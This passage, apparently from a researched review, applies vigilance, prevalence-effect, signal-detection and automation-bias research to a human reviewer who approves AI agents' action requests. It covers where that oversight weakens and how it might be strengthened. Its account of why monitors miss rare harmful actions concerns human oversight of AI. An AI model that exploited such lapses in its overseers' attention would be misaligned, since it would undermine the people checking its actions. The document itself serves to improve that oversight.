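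The hit rate fell by only about 1 percentage point between the first and last four minutes, and the data were consistent with no fall. The estimated share of trials on which people had lapsed rose from about 5% to 7%. Their criterion did not change, perhaps because the instructions told them that normal activity averaged below 500 and malicious activity above it. This suggests that a company could keep its reviewer's criterion steady by writing down what counts as enough evidence to refuse a request. The rule would have to be much less exact, though, because few requests can be reduced to a number.

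A 12-minute test can't show what happens over a working day, and attacks were far more common in the test than harmful requests are in the reviewer's queue. Gyles and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, in which at most 2% of the events were signals and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The two tasks also differed in other ways, but the rarity of the signals may explain some of the difference in results.

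The newer evidence suggests that people miss rare events more because they are reluctant to report them or their attention lapses than because their judgement gets worse, at least in short tasks with young participants. This is fairly good news for the company, since a reviewer who can still recognise a harmful request late in the day may need only a reason to look carefully and a lower threshold for objecting.

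### Missing targets because they are rare

Rarity causes misses even when people are not tired. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern, called the prevalence effect, in newly trained airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

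Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people search for less time after a long run of images without a target. Answering "nothing there" is nearly always right, so after each quick answer it seems safe to answer even faster the next time. Someone reviewing an AI agent's requests could similarly learn to approve them after reading only the first line.

People sometimes miss a rare target because they respond too fast, even though they saw it. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, participants caught many of their own mistakes. A company could therefore hold each approved action for a few seconds so that the reviewer can withdraw the approval. This will not help a reviewer who never noticed the problem. In experiments with more difficult images, rare targets remained hard to detect even when people had to slow down and could correct themselves.

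More recent work attributes much of the prevalence effect to mind-wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls more than 1,400 times. The T was present in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for the larger part of the effect.

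This result would link the prevalence effect to the underload theory, but it needs confirmation. The experiment varied how common the targets were and measured mind-wandering without manipulating it, so it cannot establish that mind-wandering caused the misses. Even its rare targets were 20 times as common as the reviewer's harmful requests.

### Bursts of frequent targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a series of experiments from 2007 in which Wolfe and colleagues tested ways to improve the detection of rare targets. Having people search in pairs, forcing them to respond more slowly, and adding other, common targets did not improve detection. It improved only when the experimenters interrupted the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also increased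 false alarms, as one would expect if people had become more willing to report a target.

A reviewer might get a burst of 20 practice requests, half of them harmful, see the correct answer after each one, and then return to the real queue. In the 2007 experiments, people received no feedback between bursts. This may have been important, because feedback on ordinary work mostly confirms that "nothing there" was correct, which could undo the effect of the burst.

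Work on other kinds of judgement also suggests that feedback influences whether people become stricter or looser about what counts. In 2018, Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots, threatening faces or unethical research proposals. As clear examples became rarer, people began to include less clear ones. They received no feedback, and later research found that this helps to explain why they became looser, whereas people in search experiments become stricter. A reviewer who never learns the outcome of any decision could therefore start refusing harmless but unusual requests instead of approving everything. Laboratory evidence does not show which tendency would be stronger in a job that involves both searching and judging.

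Seeded errors are a less concentrated version of the same remedy, and the evidence for them is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials, which are cases with a known answer, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Double screening is a demanding comparison because a second reader is expensive, and catch trials may still help someone who works alone.

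Motivation may help as well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that both measures reduce misses, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports a similar benefit from rewards. These results give some support to the idea that better job design could improve detection, which most work-design studies did not measure. However, false feedback would be a poor choice for an employer, because reviewers who discovered it would have reason to distrust true feedback too.

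Misses also tend to come close together. *Error-prone states in visual search*, a reanalysis of several search experiments, found that people were more likely to make another error shortly after making one, especially without feedback. If an audit finds that the reviewer approved a harmful request, the requests reviewed just before and after it would also be worth checking.

### The best criterion for 400 requests

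The prevalence effect looks like carelessness, but some of it is what a careful person would do if they wanted to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose the reviewer looks at a request that seems somewhat suspicious. Before reading it, they knew that harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 398 to 2. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, refusing makes sense only when the request is more likely to be harmful than harmless. The evidence must therefore be at least 398/2 = 199 times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. This number is the payoff-maximising likelihood ratio. More generally,

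best likelihood ratio = (harmless requests / harmful requests) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

In the standard version of signal detection theory, the criterion lies at a distance of

c = ln(likelihood ratio) / d′

from the midpoint between the two bell curves. If the reviewer has a sensitivity of d′ = 2, then c = ln(199)/2, or about 2.65 standard deviations above the midpoint. The average harmful request lies only 1 above it, so only about 5% of harmful requests look suspicious enough to refuse. The reviewer would catch roughly one every ten working days.

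The table compares this with other criteria. The second row uses probability matching, in which people respond about as often as signals occur. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which found strong support for it. Watchers seem to expect too many signals at first, then respond less often as they learn the true rate.

| Criterion, with d′ = 2 | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests stopped per day | All mistakes per day |
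|---|---|---|---|
| Best if both errors cost the same | 5% | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Refuses two requests a day | 25% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Best if a miss costs 20 times as much | 44% | 6 | 7.4 |
| Neutral, at the midpoint | 84% | 63 | 63.5 |

A neutral criterion, which ignores how rare harmful requests are, catches 84% of them. It also wrongly stops about 63 requests a day, and only about 1 refusal in 39 is justified. It would be the best choice if a miss were 199 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true when a request would delete a customer database, since a wrong refusal may only cause a delay of a few minutes.

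Telling the reviewer to try harder doesn't change the numbers that determine the best criterion. The reviewer might respond by objecting more often, but they would then stop many more harmless requests. Because they would hear complaints about those, while most of the harmful requests they had previously missed were never noticed, they would probably go back to objecting less often. Mackworth's finding that urging had no effect is consistent with this, although his watchers had a much simpler task.

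A company that wants reviewers to refuse more often has to make refusing worthwhile for them. It could say openly that it prefers 63 unnecessary interruptions to one lost database, and stop judging reviewers by how quickly they clear the queue. It could also make objecting easier by letting reviewers ask the agent for an explanation before deciding.

Better evidence would help even if missing a harmful request and refusing a harmless one were still treated as equally bad. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 would increase the share of harmful requests caught from 5% to 40%, with about one wrongful refusal every five days. A reviewer who had been skimming could achieve some of this improvement by trying harder, but effort cannot reveal an earlier step that the request does not show.

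The company could also send the reviewer fewer harmless requests. If it safely allowed 300 of them automatically, the reviewer would see 98 harmless requests and 2 harmful ones. If the reviewer's sensitivity stayed the same, the criterion that is best when misses and false alarms count equally would catch about 17% of the harmful requests. But a filter would probably remove the most obviously harmless requests first, leaving ones that are harder to judge, so the reviewer's sensitivity could well fall.

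People do not necessarily find the best criterion, and these percentages do not predict how a real reviewer would perform. The calculation assumes that suspicion varies along a single scale, and that the reviewer knows how common harmful requests are and weighs the consequences of errors consistently. A MITRE review of vigilance research questions several of the theory's assumptions for watching tasks, including that there is a single scale, that variation is equal in both kinds of case, and that the observer is rational.

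### How reading a request differs

Most vigilance experiments use brief signals that people miss if they look away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where an image stays until the reader decides to move on. An approval request is more like the medical image, since a reviewer whose attention lapses can go back and read it again. The prevalence experiments are therefore a better guide to reviewing requests than the clock test. However, people in those experiments search for a target they could recognise at once, whereas a harmful request may contain no suspicious words, and the reviewer may have to work out what a command would do.

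Security analysts' work is closer to the reviewer's. They investigate alerts from network-monitoring software, most of which are false, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes the work as tedious and monotonous. Unlike an alert, many approval requests give the reviewer no reason to suspect a problem, since they appear only because an agent has reached a certain kind of action.

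These differences support the argument that the vigilance decrement is weaker in real work. Real overseers are trained, can often set their own pace, and make decisions that have consequences. Colleagues also interrupt them, much as Mackworth's telephone call interrupted his watchers. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that much of the laboratory research has become unrealistic, partly because experimenters have changed the tasks to produce enough false alarms for their analysis.

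The argument is plausible but has limits. Mackworth began his experiments because real operators were missing submarines, and Gyles and colleagues cite studies that found a decrement in more naturalistic tasks. A real working day lasts far longer than a 12-minute test. Some of the features that are supposed to protect real overseers depend on how an employer arranges the job, and a reviewer working alone through a queue with a 72-second limit has few of them.

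Harmful requests are so rare that the reviewer could miss many of them from the first hour onwards, even without getting worse during the day. A break at eleven o'clock would not change that. The agent sending the requests has also usually been right before, which gives the reviewer a reason to relax that Mackworth's watchers did not have.

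## Laboratory experiments on supervising automation

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had never controlled the pointer on the dial, someone who supervises automation is usually watching a machine do work that people used to do, and the machine usually does it well. This affects how closely the person looks and what they still know how to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the consequences for operators of industrial plants and aircraft, and many later experiments examine steps in its argument.

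### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what people might expect. The designer of an automated plant may consider operators unreliable and want to remove them. But designers make errors too, and they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job can then become an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for doing them, mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

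Taking over from automation requires manual skills that decline when people only monitor. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. A formerly skilled operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner, and may also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own corrections.

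Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. A company whose senior engineers review agents' code may be in the same position, because those engineers learned to recognise bad code by writing and repairing it.

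Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation has no time for this and must act on minimal information. Researchers now use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. They use "the out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of taking over without that awareness.

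These losses matter most during a fault, when the operator needs more skill than usual.

Mackworth found a modest decline in how well people keep watch when very little happens. Bainbridge overstates this, citing his research for the claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write readings in a log does not ensure attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in, just as they can click "approve" without taking in what they are approving.

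Bainbridge then describes a more serious irony, in which a company installs a computer because it can do the job better than the operator, but asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer may consider too many factors, and decide too quickly, for anyone to follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated the work because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator should overrule the computer.

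This step applies to some AI agents better than others. An engineer can often check code in minutes that would have taken hours to write, and a company may use agents to save time rather than to get better judgement. The problem is much harder when an agent works beyond its overseer's expertise, or when its work takes as long to check as to do.

Bainbridge suggests several remedies. Automation should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Operators could also control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, their training should cover general strategies as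 well as known failures. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

Some of these remedies might backfire too. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea to human factors engineering, the field that studies how to fit systems to people, and to its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

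### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is insufficient checking of an automated system that has usually worked. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues studied it in 24 adults using a simple flight simulation (*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992). Each person used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. The automation corrected most malfunctions, and when it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

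For some people the automation had constant reliability, catching the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the group with varying reliability did better in every later one. After the fourth block, that group was catching more than 80% of the automation's failures, while the group with constant reliability still caught few.

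Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the result to people forming a view of the automation early on and no longer questioning it if nothing changes. Failure rates alone would not explain the result. Within the constant-reliability group, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions per block did not do significantly better than those whose automation missed two. Given the prevalence effect, we would expect a difference, but the subgroups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

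In the last 20 minutes, the automation stopped detecting malfunctions. The people who were used to automation with constant reliability began to detect more malfunctions themselves, but still detected fewer than the others.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with a total of 40 people, one of which appears to be this experiment. People whose only task was to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

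This suggests that people in the busier experiment could still watch the gauges well but were attending to other things. They had some reason to, since the 1992 instructions were to focus on steering and fuel while also supervising the automation. But neglecting the gauges did not measurably help the constant-reliability group, which steered and managed fuel no better than the other group.

An engineer who writes code in one window while an agent runs in another is in a similar position to the participants who had three tasks. The hypothetical reviewer, who only reads approval requests, is closer to those who had one. Theories of work design recommend variety, but these experiments suggest that the timing matters. Other work may help between periods of review, but may cause the reviewer to miss things if it is done at the same time as reviewing.

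The people with one task also had an easier job than the reviewer because the problems they had to catch were more frequent. The automation in the 1992 study missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas the reviewer sees two harmful requests a day. Their efficient monitoring does not guarantee that the reviewer will monitor efficiently too.

The results also don't mean that a company should make its automation less consistent. Automation that alternates between the two levels catches about 72% of malfunctions on average. If people catch 80% of the rest, together they catch about 94%. Automation that consistently caught 87.5% would do equally well if people caught only 55% of the malfunctions it missed, and automation that caught 99% would do better even with nobody watching. Bainbridge had warned that operators would not trust a computer deliberately made to fail more often.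 Seeded errors avoid part of this problem, because a company can add them to the queue without making its agents less reliable.

Later research supports the link between reliable automation and poor monitoring. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) reported poor monitoring of a highly reliable system, and Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people monitored less as reliability rose, a pattern that did not appear in the 1992 experiment. Complacency is common but not inevitable, since other studies suggest that people can adapt their checking to an alarm or decision aid quite well.

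### Giving the task back for a while

Bainbridge's idea of a short period of manual control in each shift has some experimental support. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people steer and manage fuel in three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been detecting too few failures took over. The control groups left the automation on throughout.

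All participants detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups were then given the task back to do manually for ten minutes. The automation resumed for the remaining 40 minutes, and both groups detected significantly more failures.

Doing the task by hand may have helped by reminding people what to look for, since they had to deal with every malfunction rather than only the ones the automation missed. This resembles the bursts of frequent targets that helped people in visual search. The change may also have helped simply by interrupting a monotonous task, as Mackworth's telephone call did. Since the control groups had no change, the comparison cannot show whether manual work was better than another interruption.

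A company could have the reviewer spend ten minutes doing some of the agents' work by hand, such as repairing a failing test without help. It would have to find out how often reviewers need to do this, since one manual period in a 90-minute experiment is weak evidence about a full working day, or about the hundredth time someone does it. Requiring it only of reviewers who miss too much would take less time, but the company would then need to measure what each reviewer misses, for example with audits or seeded errors.

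Adaptive automation is the general term for shifting tasks between person and machine as conditions change. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies in which this approach improved performance or situation awareness, reduced workload or preserved skills. The paper describes the goal as keeping people's workload within a suitable range, citing Endsley and Kiris (1995). Too little work can be as harmful as too much, because people's attention slips and they lose track of the situation.

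On this view, the reviewer should do more of the work when the queue is quiet and less when it is busy. People may do the reverse if the choice is theirs. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's (1972) observation that people let a computer make most of the assignments when their workload was light, but overrode it much more often when their workload was heavy. A company might therefore set the division of work in advance, although Bainbridge also stresses that people must know which tasks the computer is handling at any moment.

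### Taking over from automation

Experiments on taking over from automation have had more mixed results than Bainbridge's argument suggests. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes. The researchers then automated one task for ten minutes before returning it to manual control, and repeated this sequence four times in all. Participants did not perform significantly worse after the return to manual control than before.

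The program introduced small irregularities during the automated periods, and the researchers later asked people which ones they had noticed. People reported half of the irregularities in the steering task, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They had apparently followed the automation only loosely, yet could resume the task without a lasting loss.

This is weak evidence against Bainbridge, though, because each group had only six people and the automated periods were too short for skills to fade. Participants also resumed a normal task, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with someone who has to take over because something has gone wrong.

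Two studies that Bainbridge describes suggest that the effect of automation depends on what it takes over from the operator. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse (1981) found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth under abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. They reported more planning when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot gave them time to think.

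An overseer of agents might benefit in the same way if the agents handled routine edits and left the overseer time to examine unusual ones. If an agent also investigated the unusual edits and reported only its conclusion, the overseer would have less reason to think about them.

People may not take over even when they have time to act. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. Drivers can do this because they have not seen the object, or because they see it and expect the car to brake. Telling drivers to watch the road would help only those who have not seen the object.

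Bainbridge's advice about takeover depends on how quickly a failure develops and how easily the process can stop. If shutting down is simple and causes little disruption, the automation should do it. A fault that becomes dangerous within seconds requires a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. A pilot cannot pause an aircraft in the air, but an overseer can usually pause a coding agent without much harm and take 20 minutes to work out what happened. If the agent can delete a database in one second, the overseer has time to intervene only if the agent has to stop before the deletion.

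### Automation bias

Complacency is a lack of checking. Automation bias is relying on an automated system's advice, or its silence, despite available evidence to the contrary. It leads to omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow its incorrect instructions. A reviewer could make an omission error by approving a harmful request that a safety filter let through, and a commission error by refusing a harmless request that the filter flagged.

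In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people would also make omission errors without an aid. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft, pressed a button as they passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

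The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The table shows the average number of correct responses, based on the averages Skitka reports. The third-row figure for students without the aid was obtained by subtraction.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid | Difference |
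|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

The aid therefore improved performance overall while causing errors that people working without it almost never made. It prevented about 11.2 mistakes and added about 6.2. If each added mistake did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid. The reviewer's errors could easily differ in harm by more than that, since an unflagged request might delete customer data while an ordinary mistake only delays an agent.

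The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overconfidence in it cannot fully explain these results. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations come from 39 students and do not establish a cause, but they suggest that a reviewer may know that a filter makes mistakes and still treat checking as the filter's job.

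The aid did not make the work feel easier either, and students who had it were no better at steering. Checking every answer can also defeat the purpose of an aid. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports evidence of automation bias in pilots' own accounts, in simulated flights by pilots, and in student experiments outside aviation. Together these are good evidence that the bias exists, but the error rates in the table come from one student experiment with a particular aid. The students also worked for only about 67 minutes, and an event went wrong roughly every five or six minutes, so the experiment does not show how well people supervise over long periods when little goes wrong.

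### Adding a second person

In a further experiment, Skitka tested whether a second reviewer would catch what the first missed. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In a pair, both people were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had to solve a set of multiplication problems.

The pairs did no better than the people working alone. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If each person in a pair had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would have missed the same event about 10% of the time, so the pair would have missed about 0.6 events instead of 1.85.

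The two people's errors were probably not independent. They saw the same display and used the same aid, and each could assume that the other was checking. Psychologists call the tendency to make less effort in a group "social loafing". Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. Searching in pairs also did not help in Wolfe and colleagues' work on rare targets.

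The experiment does not show that a second person is useless, because the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and a pair of students who have just met may cooperate less well than a trained crew. A related NASA simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison. The company could give a second reviewer a better chance of helping by having both reviewers judge the request without seeing each other's decision or the filter's verdict.

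The same experiment tested three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second learned that they had to. A third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for the first and 3.31 for the second. Omission errors did not decline significantly in any group. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with each instruction, but this prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error.

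Training may have helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction gives people something specific to check. When the aid fails to flag an event, people have no cue and must keep checking everything. Training could therefore improve how reviewers respond to a filter's warnings without helping them find the harmful requests it lets through. A "please check carefully" label on every request would probably do little for either problem, since people soon get used to a message that never changes.

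### Holding people accountable

If people make more errors when they feel a machine has relieved them of responsibility, making them accountable might reduce those errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* considers this countermeasure, drawing on a large body of research on social accountability, which means having to justify one's judgements to others. The results for people who supervise automation are mixed.

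Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied professional pilots in a simulator of a highly automated cockpit. Extra demands on some pilots to account for their performance had no significant effect on it. Whether pilots themselves felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did seem to matter, but the researchers found this in an analysis they made after seeing the data. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable, so the finding does not show that an employer can make pilots more careful by making them feel accountable.

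*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a benefit from accountability among 52 undergraduates identifying targets in simulated combat. Their automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they were not accountable for their performance. Accountability may have led people to rely less on a poor aid and more on what they saw. However, the study was small, and its less reliable aid failed far more often than the agents in the reviewer's queue.

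The difference between the two studies may come from the participants. Professional pilots already answer for the safety of a flight, so an experimenter's request might add little, while students in a laboratory normally have nothing at stake. Experienced reviewers are more like the pilots, so telling them they are accountable could change less than the student results suggest, especially if they aren't also given more time or better information.

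A company must also decide what reviewers are accountable for. If reviewers have to explain how they reached a sample of their decisions, approvals as well as refusals, they have a reason to look at the evidence each time.

### Reliance on AI that builds over time

Most of these experiments used automation that did one narrow job, whereas AI systems can answer almost any question and people may use the same one for months. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments on how repeated use affects judgement. People relied more on AI over time when it was designed to save them effort, particularly when it gave direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

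This resembles the 1992 gauge experiment, in which people stopped catching the failures of an unchanging system. It also suggests that the form of the help affects how much people come to rely on it. An agent that presents a finished change and asks for approval is giving a direct answer. It could instead show two possible changes with the evidence for each and ask the reviewer to choose. Each request would then take the reviewer more thought, so the company could not do this 400 times a day.

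Spatola's summary is an opinion article for policymakers and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance. He also reports that advice from human experts still influenced people's decisions more than advice from algorithms did. Deference to AI may therefore be partly an ordinary response to expertise, and warnings about machines specifically would then be less likely to remove it.

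The Straits Times reports that two academics at the Wharton business school have proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own and giving up control of one's thinking. This goes further than the omission errors in Skitka's experiment, where people still knew how to respond to a gauge once they noticed it. A reviewer who has surrendered in this way might read the whole request and the agent's explanation without forming their own view of whether the action is safe.

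Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect an AI system's failures after repeated exposure to it. The reliance he describes takes time to develop, so a new reviewer's first-week results would not be enough. The company could give reviewers similar sets of seeded errors in their first week and again after three months, and compare their hits and false alarms.

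## Studies that changed the work of people overseeing AI

Researchers have recently begun applying theories of work design to people who oversee AI. They have restricted overseers' options, redesigned their screens and given them more control over which cases to check. Most of these studies measure how the work feels to overseers, or whether the final decision was right. Few count the AI errors that overseers catch, which is probably the result a company cares about most.

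### Fewer choices for drone overseers

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI system narrows an overseer's options. They analysed results from 274 people recruited online. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying itself, shown next to readings such as battery level, altitude and wind speed. Towards the end of each video, a sound warned of a critical situation and the screen highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later the video disappeared, and the person had seven seconds to choose an action to prevent a crash.

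Participants all saw six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, but the AI could grey out those it did not recommend. One group could select only one action, and the other groups could select two, four or all six. In each of the first nine scenarios, only one action would save the drone, and the AI always left that action available. The tenth scenario always ended in a crash so that the researchers could ask about responsibility after a failure. They excluded it from the accuracy calculation. After each decision, participants explained their choice in writing and learned whether the drone had survived. They rated the work on seven-point scales after scenarios 1, 5, 9 and 10.

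People with one option made faster and more accurate decisions than every other group and found the task less demanding than people with four or six options did. They also felt less autonomous than every other group and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. Motivation, measured only by whether people had fun performing the task, did not differ between the groups.

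The table shows the average ratings implied by the study's statistical model after the first and ninth decisions.

| Selectable actions | Autonomy after 1st | Autonomy after 9th | Meaningfulness after 1st | Meaningfulness after 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 4.72 |
| 2 | 4.62 | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.43 |

People with one option scored 0.2 to 0.5 points below the other groups on autonomy at the start, and 0.6 to 0.9 points below by the ninth decision. The gap widened mostly because the other groups felt more autonomous as they gained practice. Having a single option may therefore have limited this growth more than it reduced people's sense of autonomy. However, some of the changes were not statistically significant, and people used the system for only about ten minutes.

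Participants felt about as free with two options as with six. An AI could therefore rule out clearly bad actions without making its overseer feel powerless. Faas and colleagues point out that an employer could abuse this by offering choices with little practical effect, like the pseudo-options Sterz and colleagues describe. For example, a reviewer whose only options are "approve" and "approve with a comment" cannot stop anything.

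People with no real choice may also try to control the decision indirectly. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues in which loan officers entered applicants' details into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the details to influence the outcome. An overseer who did this would be harder to supervise than one who could openly disagree.

### Why a perfect AI limits the result

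In the nine scored scenarios, the AI never ruled out the right action. People given only one option could either follow the recommendation or let the drone crash, so their high accuracy reflected the AI's accuracy, apart from any times they failed to click within seven seconds.

A less reliable AI whose single recommendation was right 80% of the time might also have beaten the groups with a choice, because the statistical model implies that they saved roughly 50 to 70% of drones in the later rounds. But most participants presumably had little experience with drones, and skilled pilots might need less help. In the first round, people with six options were about 16 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but this difference had almost disappeared by the ninth. Narrowing the options may therefore help beginners most, although the groups with a choice did not differ significantly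 in accuracy over all nine rounds.

High overall accuracy is not evidence of good oversight here, just as it isn't for the reviewer who approves everything. A company needs overseers to correct the AI when it is wrong, and someone with only one option cannot do that. The drone AI made no mistakes that anyone could correct, so the experiment could not measure whether restricting people's choices changes how many mistakes they catch.

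An experiment by De Vreede and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues discuss, had a similar result. People who always had AI support felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could choose, for each decision, whether to see it. Having this choice may have lowered performance simply because people used the mostly accurate support less often.

One result seems to favour autonomy. Among the 205 drone overseers who had a choice, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of felt autonomy. Work design theory predicts this, but success could equally have made people feel autonomous. They rated their autonomy after learning whether the drone had crashed, and one of the two statements they rated was about being able to decide independently how to prevent crashes. Someone who had just saved the drone had good reason to agree with it. People who understood the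 task better may also have felt freer and chosen better.

The experimenters varied how many actions people could select, but they found no clear difference in how much autonomy people felt with two, four or six options. They therefore couldn't use these groups to test how a change in felt autonomy affects accuracy.

Ratings of meaningfulness and motivation were not related to accuracy. People who gave higher ratings on either took longer to decide, but only by about a tenth of a second for each point on the scale. They may have thought harder, or less interested people may have hurried to finish, but a tenth of a second does not suggest much extra care. Motivation could matter more in an ordinary shift, when an overseer has to keep watching while nothing happens. The study did not test this, because every drone video ended in an emergency that a sound announced.

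Restricting choices could also affect how responsible people feel. *Don't blame me* (2026), by the same research group, examined this for a support system that limited the available interventions, particularly when the system was wrong. Limiting overseers' options did not change how responsible they held the AI and its developer. The paper recommends that designers help overseers understand how responsibility is distributed and discourage them from treating the AI as a moral agent.

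### Graders who did the AI's work again

Too much freedom can also be a problem if overseers don't know what their job is. Faas and colleagues saw this in the workshops they derived their design considerations from. Four groups of three people with grading experience, two groups from computer science and two from psychology, oversaw an AI that marked student tests. They had printouts of the answers, a sample solution and the AI's marks, and 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

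Most participants began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later called this inefficient, because they still had to read and assess everything and then compare the marks as well. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant said the format of the answers had made them fall back into their old grading habits, even though they knew they were supposed to oversee the AI.

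The groups then came up with more selective approaches. They could check extreme marks and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worst, or look for students who had failed because of an overly strict mark. Some also considered checking the tests that were easiest or most fun.

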